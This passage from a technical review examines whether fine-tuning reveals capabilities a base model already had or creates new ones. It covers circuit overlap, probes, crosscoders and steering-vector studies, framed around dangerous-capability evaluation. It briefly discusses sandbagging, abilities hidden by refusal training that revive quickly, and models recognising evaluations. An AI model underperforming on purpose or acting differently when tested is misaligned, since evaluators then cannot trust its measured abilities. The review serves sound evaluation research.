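Faithfulness is more informative when the gain is large. If fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82, a circuit that had not improved would have a faithfulness of only 0.06. But a model with an accuracy of 0.05 can hardly do the task, so it is doubtful that any of its circuits is a circuit for that task.

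The circuits Prakash and colleagues found from scratch in the two arithmetic models were much larger, with 175 heads each. In Goat-7B, 54 of the original 72 heads (75%) appear again in the same group. This could be read as reuse, but the Jaccard overlap is only 54/(72 + 175 − 54), or 0.28, which suggests a new circuit. Even if all 72 heads had reappeared, the overlap would have been only 0.41, because the new circuit is so much larger.

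The circuit sizes also depend partly on the researchers' choice of cutoff, because path patching ranks heads but has no natural point at which to stop including them. The researchers started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model, then pruned. A company could choose cutoffs that favor the verdict it wants.

### What the extra heads do

Prakash and colleagues reply that the additional heads do the same job as the old ones. To show this, they worked out what information each group of heads carries. Suppose the object the model should name comes first in prompt A's list and fifth in prompt B's. The researchers copy the activations of certain heads from the run on A into the run on B. If the model then names the first object in B's list, those heads must carry the object's position. If it names the object from A, they carry the object itself.

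In this way they found that Llama-7B tracks objects mostly by position. One group of heads detects the right box's position in the list, another passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a third uses it to retrieve the object. They could not determine what the fourth group does. The groups have the same functions in all the tuned models. In the arithmetic models, the added heads belong to the existing groups, and the researchers found no additional step.

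This is good evidence that the tuned models follow the same procedure as the original, but it does not settle whether to attribute the higher score to the original model or to the fine-tuning. If the danger threshold were an accuracy of 0.75, the original model would be below it and Goat-7B above it. An evaluator could agree that the original model already had the procedure and still attribute the extra accuracy to fine-tuning.

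Cross-model patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, gives more direct evidence. When they copied the outputs of Goat's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B, Llama's accuracy rose to Goat's level. Llama's later layers could therefore use the better signal without further training. But the outputs of Goat's heads depend on earlier parts of Goat, including anything fine-tuning changed there, and the patch included heads that were not in the original circuit. The experiment shows that the improvement passes through the patched heads, but it may have started elsewhere in the network.

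A result in the appendix is arguably better evidence of a hidden ability than any of the faithfulness scores. The researchers ran the 175 heads of Goat's circuit in the untuned Llama-7B, using Llama's own weights and replacing the output of every other head with its average. Accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model, an increase equal to 69% of Goat's gain. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads outside the circuit lower the chance of a right answer, so disabling them helps. If so, the original model could already track objects better than its score suggested. However, FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy only to 0.69, or 19% of the gain. In both cases, the researchers knew which heads to keep only because they had studied a tuned model.

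### Training a model on a task it already does

Prakash and colleagues studied models trained on material other than the task being tested. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) instead trained GPT-2-small, an old model with 144 attention heads, on the task itself. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right continuation is "Rebecca". Other researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task in detail. Some heads detect that "Mark" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

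They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference is how much higher "Rebecca" scores than "Mark". This difference averaged 3.55 in the original model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. They then trained the model on 6,360 sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data), and reported each new circuit's score and how much its new components added. Subtracting the added amount from the new circuit's score gives the old circuit's score, and the gain can then be split as for Goat-7B.

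| Epochs | Full model | Original circuit alone | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.09 | |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 53% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 72% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 86% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 97% |

With longer training, the old circuit thus accounted for more of the gain. This is a problem for effort limits, which are based on the assumption that more training is a sign that the training built something new.

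Chhabra and colleagues call the effect amplification. The old heads performed their functions more strongly, and some new heads began performing the same functions. A few backup heads, which had previously taken over only when the researchers disabled the main ones, became regular name movers. The direct contribution of one of these to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Cross-model patching results were consistent with this account, since copying the tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model improved its performance.

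However, the original model already preferred the right name by a wide margin, and most of the increase from 3.55 to 26.83 is greater confidence in answers that were already right. One would expect a model to keep using its existing circuit in this situation.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden abilities. The researchers trained GPT-2-small to give wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the logit difference fell to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. Most of the damage was in the heads of the original circuit. They then retrained this model on correct sentences, and the heads returned to their old roles.

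An evaluator who had only the damaged model would have seen it fail, and then succeed after fine-tuning on thousands of examples. The same heads returned to the same roles, which suggests that the training mostly restored an ability that was still there in some form. Chhabra and colleagues could recognise the old roles because they had a copy of the model from before the damage, but an evaluator who suspects that a model is sandbagging would usually have no earlier copy to compare it with.

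### Tasks the model mostly fails

These results come from models that could do the task before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that such cases are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, which people use when a model performs badly. For example, GPT-2 already gets about 98% of the name sentences right. They therefore chose five kinds of math problem that their models did poorly on before fine-tuning.

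Most of the work used Pythia-1.4B. Before fine-tuning, the model found the least common multiple of two numbers 18.8% of the time, and it continued a number sequence correctly 15.7% of the time. Fine-tuning all its weights raised both figures to about 91%. On sums and differences of numbers up to 500, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 63.6%.

The researchers found circuits with EAP-IG, using $m = 5$, and kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. They repeated this at ten checkpoints during training and measured how many nodes and edges changed from one checkpoint to the next:

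$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n \, N_{\text{first}}}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that changed in the $i$-th step between checkpoints, $n$ is the number of steps, and $N_{\text{first}}$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the first circuit. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The circuits changed less and less as training went on. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two larger models (2.7 and 6.7 billion weights) and with several fine-tuning methods. They concluded that fine-tuning keeps most of the components but rewires them into a new circuit.

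To check whether the rewiring mattered, they also gave more trainable weights to the five layers in which the most edges had changed, in a new round of fine-tuning. On sums up to 300, the model scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. So the changed edges do seem to mark places where training improves performance.

The stability of the nodes is weak evidence of reuse, because a component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose a head has ten edges in the circuit and training replaces each independently with a probability of one half. The chance that the head loses all ten is about 0.1%, so half the edges in a circuit could change while nearly every node remained. An evaluator who counted shared nodes would therefore see reuse almost regardless of what the training had done.

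### A faithful circuit for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues report a curious fact about the models before fine-tuning. Although these models gave mostly wrong answers, their circuits were highly faithful: above 80% on most tasks, and 77.5% at the lowest among the five main ones. The explanation is in how they define faithfulness,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \left(1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}\right) \times 100\%,$$

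where $F$ uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A circuit does well on this measure if it gives much the same output as the full model, and the output need not be correct. If a model answered "12" to every question about common multiples, it would have a perfectly faithful circuit for answering "12".

A large overlap between the circuits before and after fine-tuning may show only that the model could already read the question, which is a serious problem for evaluators who use this test. A model that fails at common multiples can still read two numbers, recognise the question and write a number in reply. The components that do this will probably still be in use after fine-tuning, along with whatever now computes the answer.

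Measuring accuracy instead does not help if the original model never succeeds, because $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are then both zero and faithfulness, their ratio, is undefined. Evaluators need a stopping rule mainly for such models. If the model occasionally succeeds, as Pythia-1.4B did, researchers could at least build the circuit from its correct answers alone.

Wang and colleagues checked that the early circuits were more than noise. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for example by changing a number or swapping plus for minus, and looked for the circuit again. The circuit's edges changed much less in the pretrained model than in a model with random weights. This shows that pretraining had given the network an orderly way to process arithmetic questions, but that processing could consist of reading and formatting. A more demanding control would use prompts that look the same but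 require no arithmetic, such as an instruction to copy the second number. If the circuit for copying overlapped with the tuned circuit just as much, the overlap would not be evidence of a shared arithmetic mechanism.

### Two known skills in a new combination

Wang and colleagues also studied two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45. They combined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, and compared this "union circuit" with the circuit for the two-step problems. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges in each, 69 were the same. The circuits for the two simple tasks shared 51 of their top 100 edges, and the addition circuit shared 42 with the circuit for number sequences.

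The union circuit was also useful for deciding which layers should have more trainable weights during training. This use of it led to 65.5% accuracy on two-step problems, compared with 67.2% for the two-step circuit and 62.3% for randomly chosen layers. However, the published comparison does not show how much each simple circuit overlaps with the two-step circuit by itself. If the addition circuit alone shared 60 or 65 edges with the two-step circuit, combining the simple circuits would explain little of the overlap.

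Before fine-tuning, the model got only 0.9% of the two-step problems right under the prompts the researchers used. If the overlap is a sign of reuse, fine-tuning taught the model to use two skills it already had to some degree, one after the other. A mechanistic test would probably classify the result as revealed because most of the parts were old, even though the model had rarely solved the combined task before. The same problem arises with the imaginary model that reads code well but loses track of memory, and with many dangerous tasks, which consist of ordinary steps in an unusual order. A rule based on circuits would have to specify whether old parts are enough, or whether the original model must also have been able to combine them.

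### Why the studies disagree

The three studies disagree partly because their tasks differed, and each could be correct about its own case. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B got two-thirds of the box questions right and GPT-2-small got nearly all of the names right, so training could improve a mechanism that already worked. Wang and colleagues started with models that failed most of the time, and these may have had no such mechanism.

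The methods also bias the results towards different answers. Prakash and colleagues let the circuit grow, and it grew from 72 heads to 175. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed 5% of the edges, so an edge could enter the circuit only if another one left. If fine-tuning had only added edges and left the old ones working, the weaker old edges would still have dropped out of the top 5%, and the result would have looked like rewiring.

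Prakash and colleagues compared lists of attention heads, which are nodes in a circuit, and did not count changes in the edges connecting them. Wang and colleagues also found that nodes were fairly stable. The two groups may have seen much the same thing, which Prakash's group called "enhancement" when looking at heads and Wang's group called "new circuits" when looking at edges.

Researchers also define "faithfulness" in different ways. Goat's circuit had an accuracy of 0.77 in Llama-7B, where the full model's accuracy was 0.66. Prakash and colleagues' formula turns these accuracies into a faithfulness of 117%, while Wang and colleagues' formula gives 83%. The score can also vary with how researchers ablate (disable) the rest of the network. A regulator that required "at least 85% faithfulness" would therefore also need to specify the formula, the circuit's size and the ablation method.

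Resolving the disagreement would require applying one method to tasks ranging from those a model has mastered to those it cannot do at all. If the old circuit's share of the gain fell steadily as the tasks became harder, the test would be measuring actual reuse of an existing mechanism. The three studies do not provide this comparison.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

More recent work uses newer models and includes reinforcement learning. Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) took models of roughly one to seven billion weights that had learned to reason at length before answering, and compared their circuits with those of the original models. They looked for "emergent heads", which are in the tuned model's circuit but not in the original's.

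The results depended on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads to the circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most of the added heads stayed. The reinforcement learning method GRPO, which has the model try a problem several times and favours the attempts that score above average, added few heads. During GRPO training, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. In a model trained on a stronger model's answers, about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads were still active, along with many new ones.

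Park and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing pathways, while supervised training adds new ones. Their ablations don't establish this, though it may be true on average. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling the emergent heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The evidence from their own supervised training is better, since disabling about ten of the added heads brought many scores close to zero.

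They also took the heads that became active after 100 steps of GRPO and multiplied their activations by 1.3 in the original model. If training had only strengthened heads that already worked, this should have given a similar improvement. The score on the MATH benchmark rose from 56 to 60, compared with about 67 after the actual training. But halving the same activations raised it to 63, so the improvement can't be due to strengthening those heads.

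The researchers found these circuits by contrasting how the two models begin their answers. The original model begins with "To determine the..." and the reasoning model with "Okay, so I have this problem...", so the emergent heads may partly be heads for starting to write in a reflective style. Finding a circuit for detecting security flaws would require prompts that differ in the flaw itself.

Another approach is to predict how fine-tuning will change the circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tests several such predictions for Mistral-7B by counting how many of the top 50 components match those in the fully tuned model's circuit. Predictions that stayed close to the original model's circuit missed some of the changes that training produced. Even a good understanding of the original model is therefore not enough to predict which components fine-tuning will use.

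### A behaviour that the original model shows in another format

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined why a model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question will often change it when the user adds "I think the answer is B." They call this caving, and studied it in six groups of models with between 0.5 and 70 billion weights.

In three of the models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed between 69% and 92% of the changed answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. To test whether later training had created this habit, the researchers took the original model's weights that determine what these heads attend to and what they output, and copied them into the finished assistant. The assistant still gave in to the hint about as often as before, so the training had not created the habit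 by changing those weights.

Comparing the models in chat format would have wrongly suggested that the assistants had learned to cave, because most of the original models could barely answer questions in that format and so had few right answers to abandon. When Gupta and colleagues presented the questions as plain text, the original models caved often. Fine-tuning the original Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it cave in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads reversed between 54% and 73% of the changed answers in the model trained on about 200 examples.

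This is one of the clearest cases of revealing in the literature. The original model already showed the behaviour in another format, and the same heads produced it after fine-tuning. It also suggests what an evaluator can do when the original model fails the task, which is to search for a version it can do before looking for a circuit. If the flaw-finding model can't give a line number but can pick the flawed program out of two, the evaluator would identify the circuit it uses to pick and look for that circuit after fine-tuning.

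Gupta and colleagues also ran cross-model patching in both directions. In two training pipelines, they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the final model, after reinforcement learning, and the version just before it. For hints like the one above, the swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of susceptibility. Unlike faithfulness, these percentages measure only the difference between the two models.

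The swap did not always meet the standard for success that had been set in advance. In one pipeline, some random sets of layers initially had nearly the same effect as the chosen six, but these sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. A second round left out such layers, and all 20 random sets in each pipeline then moved less than 30% of the difference. This second round was needed to show that the six layers were special.

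It is less clear how far these findings extend to dangerous capabilities. Following a hint requires the model to notice a letter and repeat it, and eight heads can do most of that. Planning a cyberattack presumably involves much more of the network. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, also provides only weak evidence. The final stage of reinforcement learning did not change its susceptibility, but that training changed its weights 45 times less than it changed those of the eight-billion-weight version. Before fine-tuning, some models will also fail every version of a task that evaluators can devise, so there will be no earlier circuit to compare with the new one.

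## Can probes, feature comparisons or the size of the weight change show it instead?

Comparing circuits only works if the original model can already do the task to some extent. Researchers can also look for a mechanism that existed before fine-tuning in other ways. They can train a probe to read the right answer from the original model's activations, even if the model then writes a wrong one. They can compare the concepts that the model represents before and after fine-tuning. They can also look for the smallest change to the original model's weights that produces the same improvement, because a very small change is unlikely to have added a new skill.

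### Reading the answer out before training

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues define a capability by what a simple readout can find in the activations. They divide each input $x$ into an identifier, which indicates the task, and the data $x_d$ to which the task applies. The right answer is $f_C(x_d)$. A model $M$ with $L$ layers has the capability $C$ if, for every input in the task's range, there is a layer $l \leq L$ such that

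$$\text{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d),$$

where $\text{Read}_l$ is a linear readout, or weighted sum, of the activations at that layer. The model's final output does not matter. If a readout at layer 20 gives the line number of every security flaw, the flaw-finding model has the capability, even if it goes on to refuse the request.

Jain and colleagues call this an idealised definition and do not expect large models to fit it perfectly. They restrict it to a range of inputs because a capability can be real and still have limits. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, but it gives wrong results for numbers that are too large for it.

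They then studied what fine-tuning does to a capability in small models whose abilities they knew. They built some models with Tracr, which compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. One model learned mainly to count the letter "a", and they then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get all the training answers right by counting "a" and adding one.

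When "b" was rare in pretraining, the model learned this shortcut. It failed on new strings without the pattern, and a linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from its activations. After fine-tuning in small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a"s and reduced its performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small, localised addition a "wrapper". Fine-tuning in larger steps sometimes changed the underlying computation, so whether fine-tuning only adds a wrapper depends partly on the training settings.

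The counting experiment also shows why reuse of an old mechanism isn't enough. A mechanistic test would correctly show that the tuned model had reused its "a" counter, but the model couldn't count "b" before or after tuning. An evaluator would notice this only by testing the model on strings without the pattern.

### Reviving a hidden ability

The researchers next trained the fine-tuned models to count "a" again. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps if "b" had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if "b" had been rare. A comparison model, which had learned to count "b" first, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The paper's abstract says revival takes "only a few gradient steps", which understates the slower cases.

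A test with short children's stories was more realistic. The researchers pretrained models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. Probes could still detect twists in the models' activations. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories contained twists, the same as for a control model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the shares were 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, they were 75% and 81%.

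The difference appeared early and was gone by the end, so an evaluator who compared only the final scores would have missed it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each seems to come from about 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

These experiments are most relevant to refusals and sandbagging, where someone has trained a model not to use an ability. They suggest that such training often leaves the ability in place. But in an elicitation experiment, the evaluator sees a model fail before fine-tuning and succeed afterward, and doesn't know whether it already had the ability.

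### When the probe does the work

Jain and colleagues' definition depends heavily on the probe being linear. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that a language model's activations preserve all the information in its input, at least if they are treated as exact real numbers. A powerful probe could therefore do the whole task from the activations, so without that restriction even a model that had never seen any code would count as being able to code.

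Linear probes are much weaker, but their results can still mislead. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 programs, so its accuracy on a training set that small is uninformative. On new programs, it may succeed by detecting a function that often appears in flawed code rather than the flaw itself.

The best safeguard is to run the same probe on a model that lacks the ability, as Jain and colleagues did with their control. If the probe does equally well on both models, it is not measuring anything the original model had learned about the task. But a proper control for a large model's security skills would be a similar model trained without code, which is very expensive. A copy with random weights is easy to make, but a probe may do better on the original model only because that model has learned to process text in general.

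A failed probe is not strong evidence that an ability is missing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, which is close to training a linear probe. The tuned model did badly on grade-school math problems, while other small changes to Olmo3-7B worked much better. They see no reason to count only linearly encoded knowledge as already present. A model that needs 500 words of reasoning to solve a problem may also have no answer in its activations for a probe to find before it starts writing.

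A model can also contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers found a direction in the original model's activations associated with backtracking. Adding it to the activations of the fine-tuned reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding a direction found in the reasoning model. Neither direction made the original model backtrack when added to its activations.

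The representation therefore existed before fine-tuning, but the original model did not use it to change course. The researchers suspect that it stands for a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. Fine-tuning seems to have linked the representation to the behaviour, but a probe would have found the representation in the original model and made it look as if fine-tuning had only revealed an existing behaviour.

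### Comparing features before and after training

Researchers must decide in advance what a probe should look for. Some methods from model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, search for differences without being told what to look for. A common one is the crosscoder, a small network that describes two models' activations with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature is supposed to correspond to a concept, such as a request for something harmful.

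For a text $x$, the crosscoder assigns each feature $j$ a strength $f_j(x)$, which is usually zero. It then reconstructs the activations of both models:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here "base" is the original model and "chat" is the model after fine-tuning as an assistant. The strengths are the same for both, but each feature has a separate direction $d_j$ in each model, and $b$ is a constant. If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model, the length of its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the two lengths:

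$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

The score is 0.5 when a feature's chat and base directions have equal lengths. If the chat direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0.1, the score is 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those that score above 0.9 as found only in the chat model.

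Minder and colleagues show that this classification often goes wrong in the original version of the method, which adds a penalty of $f_j(x)(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for each feature to keep the description simple. Suppose a concept exists in both models but is weaker in the base model. Including it in the base reconstruction may reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, in which case training sets the base direction to zero. The concept then looks new even though the base model already had it. They call this "complete shrinkage".

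The other error, "latent decoupling", comes from how the penalty is calculated. A shared feature adds $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the penalty. If the crosscoder instead describes the same concept with one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, the two together add $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$. This is the same amount, so the penalty doesn't push training toward the shared feature. The researchers found such pairs, in which each feature appeared to be unique to one model but both pointed in exactly the same direction.

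Researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. The original method classified 3,176 features as chat-only. To detect features misclassified this way, the researchers measured how well each one could help explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features failed this check.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It fixes the average number of active features per input and does not penalize the lengths. Using two features for one concept now counts twice toward that number, so training favors a single shared feature.

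### What a new feature means

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the new features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the half of the selected features ranked most specific to the chat model reduced the difference from the real chat model's predictions by 50% over the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as all its features together. A crosscoder could therefore miss much of what had changed for a task that requires a long answer, such as writing a working cyberattack.

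Many of the chat-only features concerned the assistant's role, activating on harmful requests, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% activated mostly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. These features are not closely related to any dangerous capability.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This is the main problem for elicitation, because fine-tuning that reveals an existing ability would often make old features respond to new inputs. A count of new features could therefore include features linked to abilities that fine-tuning revealed as well as to abilities it created.

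A feature comparison can also miss something that fine-tuning taught the model. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model an unpublished access code. The model might store the code as a new association between concepts it already had, such as "door", "password" and individual digits. The original and fine-tuned models could then have all the same features, although the original had no way of knowing the code. Teaching a model to use two known skills in sequence might add no new features for the same reason.

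*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) modifies the crosscoder to better find features that only one model has, and applies it to models of different designs. It notes that Anthropic used model diffing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviours related to recognising evaluations emerged during training. Model diffing suits this task because developers may not know which changes to look for. But it is easier to detect that a behaviour has appeared than to determine whether the model could already produce it.

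### Rebuilding the improvement in the original model

Another approach is to rebuild the tuned model's ability from parts of the original model and measure how much of the improvement returns. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this for reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way.

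The researchers first sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that made the original model more likely to take that kind of step. As the original model solved new problems, both models predicted each next token. The researchers kept the token when the predictions matched. Otherwise, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and added the matching vector to the original model before letting it continue.

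The table gives results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Distillation" means supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Original model | Training method | Original score | With steering | Tuned model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
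| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for distillation, but the average is that high only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. Park and colleagues drew a similar contrast from their circuits.

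The experiment's controls support part of this, because they show that both the vectors and their timing mattered. The original model did worse with random vectors than with no steering. With the trained vectors but randomly chosen categories, it recovered only 20% to 28% of the gain.

However, the reasoning model took part in solving every problem, so the original model did not have to decide when to check its work or start again. If that decision is the hard part, the original model lacked something important. An evaluator could describe the result as an old ability that needed better timing or as a new ability to manage old steps.

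Steering a small share of the tokens could still pass the answer to the original model. Venhoff and colleagues argue that their steering was too sparse for this, since they steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. But steering 10% of a 500-token solution involves 50 choices. A choice among 15 categories carries up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits, so 50 choices could carry almost 200 bits, and an answer between 0 and 999 needs only 10 bits. There is no sign that the system communicated answers in this way.

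The low figures for distillation are also hard to interpret. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, distillation may have taught new reasoning steps, or their vectors may have been a poor way to reproduce those steps. High recovery is therefore more informative than low recovery.

### Training only a small part

Researchers can train the small change directly instead of relying on a second model. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They left all the original weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 trained numbers compared with 8 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the results were close to those of full training.

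| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Only vectors trained | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |

The scores of 0.6% and 1.1% understate the models' arithmetic ability, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a particular box format. Using other prompts and a more flexible grader, Venhoff and colleagues found that the same two untrained models solved 51.9% and 45.6% of GSM8K problems. Most of the improvement from near zero was therefore probably due to format. If 51.9% is the fairer starting point for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors added about 22 points, not 73.

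Sinii and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the reasoning ability was already there. They acknowledge that this depends on a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. The assumption is plausible for a vector computed by comparing the model's activations on two kinds of prompt. It is less secure for 131,000 trained parameters, because training can store in them whatever raises the reward.

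In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single such vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It closed more than half of the gap to full training across six math benchmarks. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

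This is very strong evidence that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability, because the word "To" contains no mathematics. Evaluators who find a small change that works can likewise try to express it as a prompt. If a prompt with no information about the task produces the same improvement, the original model had the ability.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the change much further. Its method trains a few numbers that control how to recombine the strongest directions already in each of the model's weight matrices. Many matrices share the same numbers. With 13 trained numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 and 120 trained numbers reached only 83% and 84%.

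The starting score is again uncertain. In another of the paper's experiments, with different settings, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 numbers and to 53.2% after training 196, compared with 55.2% after full training. Training 196 numbers therefore produced 87% of the full gain.

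Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the model already had the required knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by encouraging longer answers. They tested only mathematics and do not claim that the result extends to other fields.

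In most of these studies, the original model could already solve many of the problems. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) includes a harder test, although its models generate images. It uses prompts that the original model had failed with three different random seeds. With a fourth seed, that model succeeded 14.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this rate by 64 percentage points, and steering vectors reproduced 97.7% of the increase. Because the original model sometimes succeeded on these prompts, the test does not cover abilities that never appear before training.

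### How much a small update can carry

A weight change stored as $P$ numbers of $q$ bits each can take only $2^{qP}$ possible values, so it carries at most $qP$ bits of information. The 13 trained numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

In the smallest form of LoRA, the method that produced Goat-7B, the update to each weight matrix has rank 1, which means that it is the product of one column of $d$ numbers and one row of $k$ numbers:

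$$\Delta W = a\,b^{\top}, \qquad \text{information} \leq q(d + k).$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per number, the limit is $16 \times 8{,}192 = 131{,}072$ bits, or 16 kilobytes. A good language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, so this is enough for about 22,000 words, which could be a long technical manual. Trained updates probably store much less than this.

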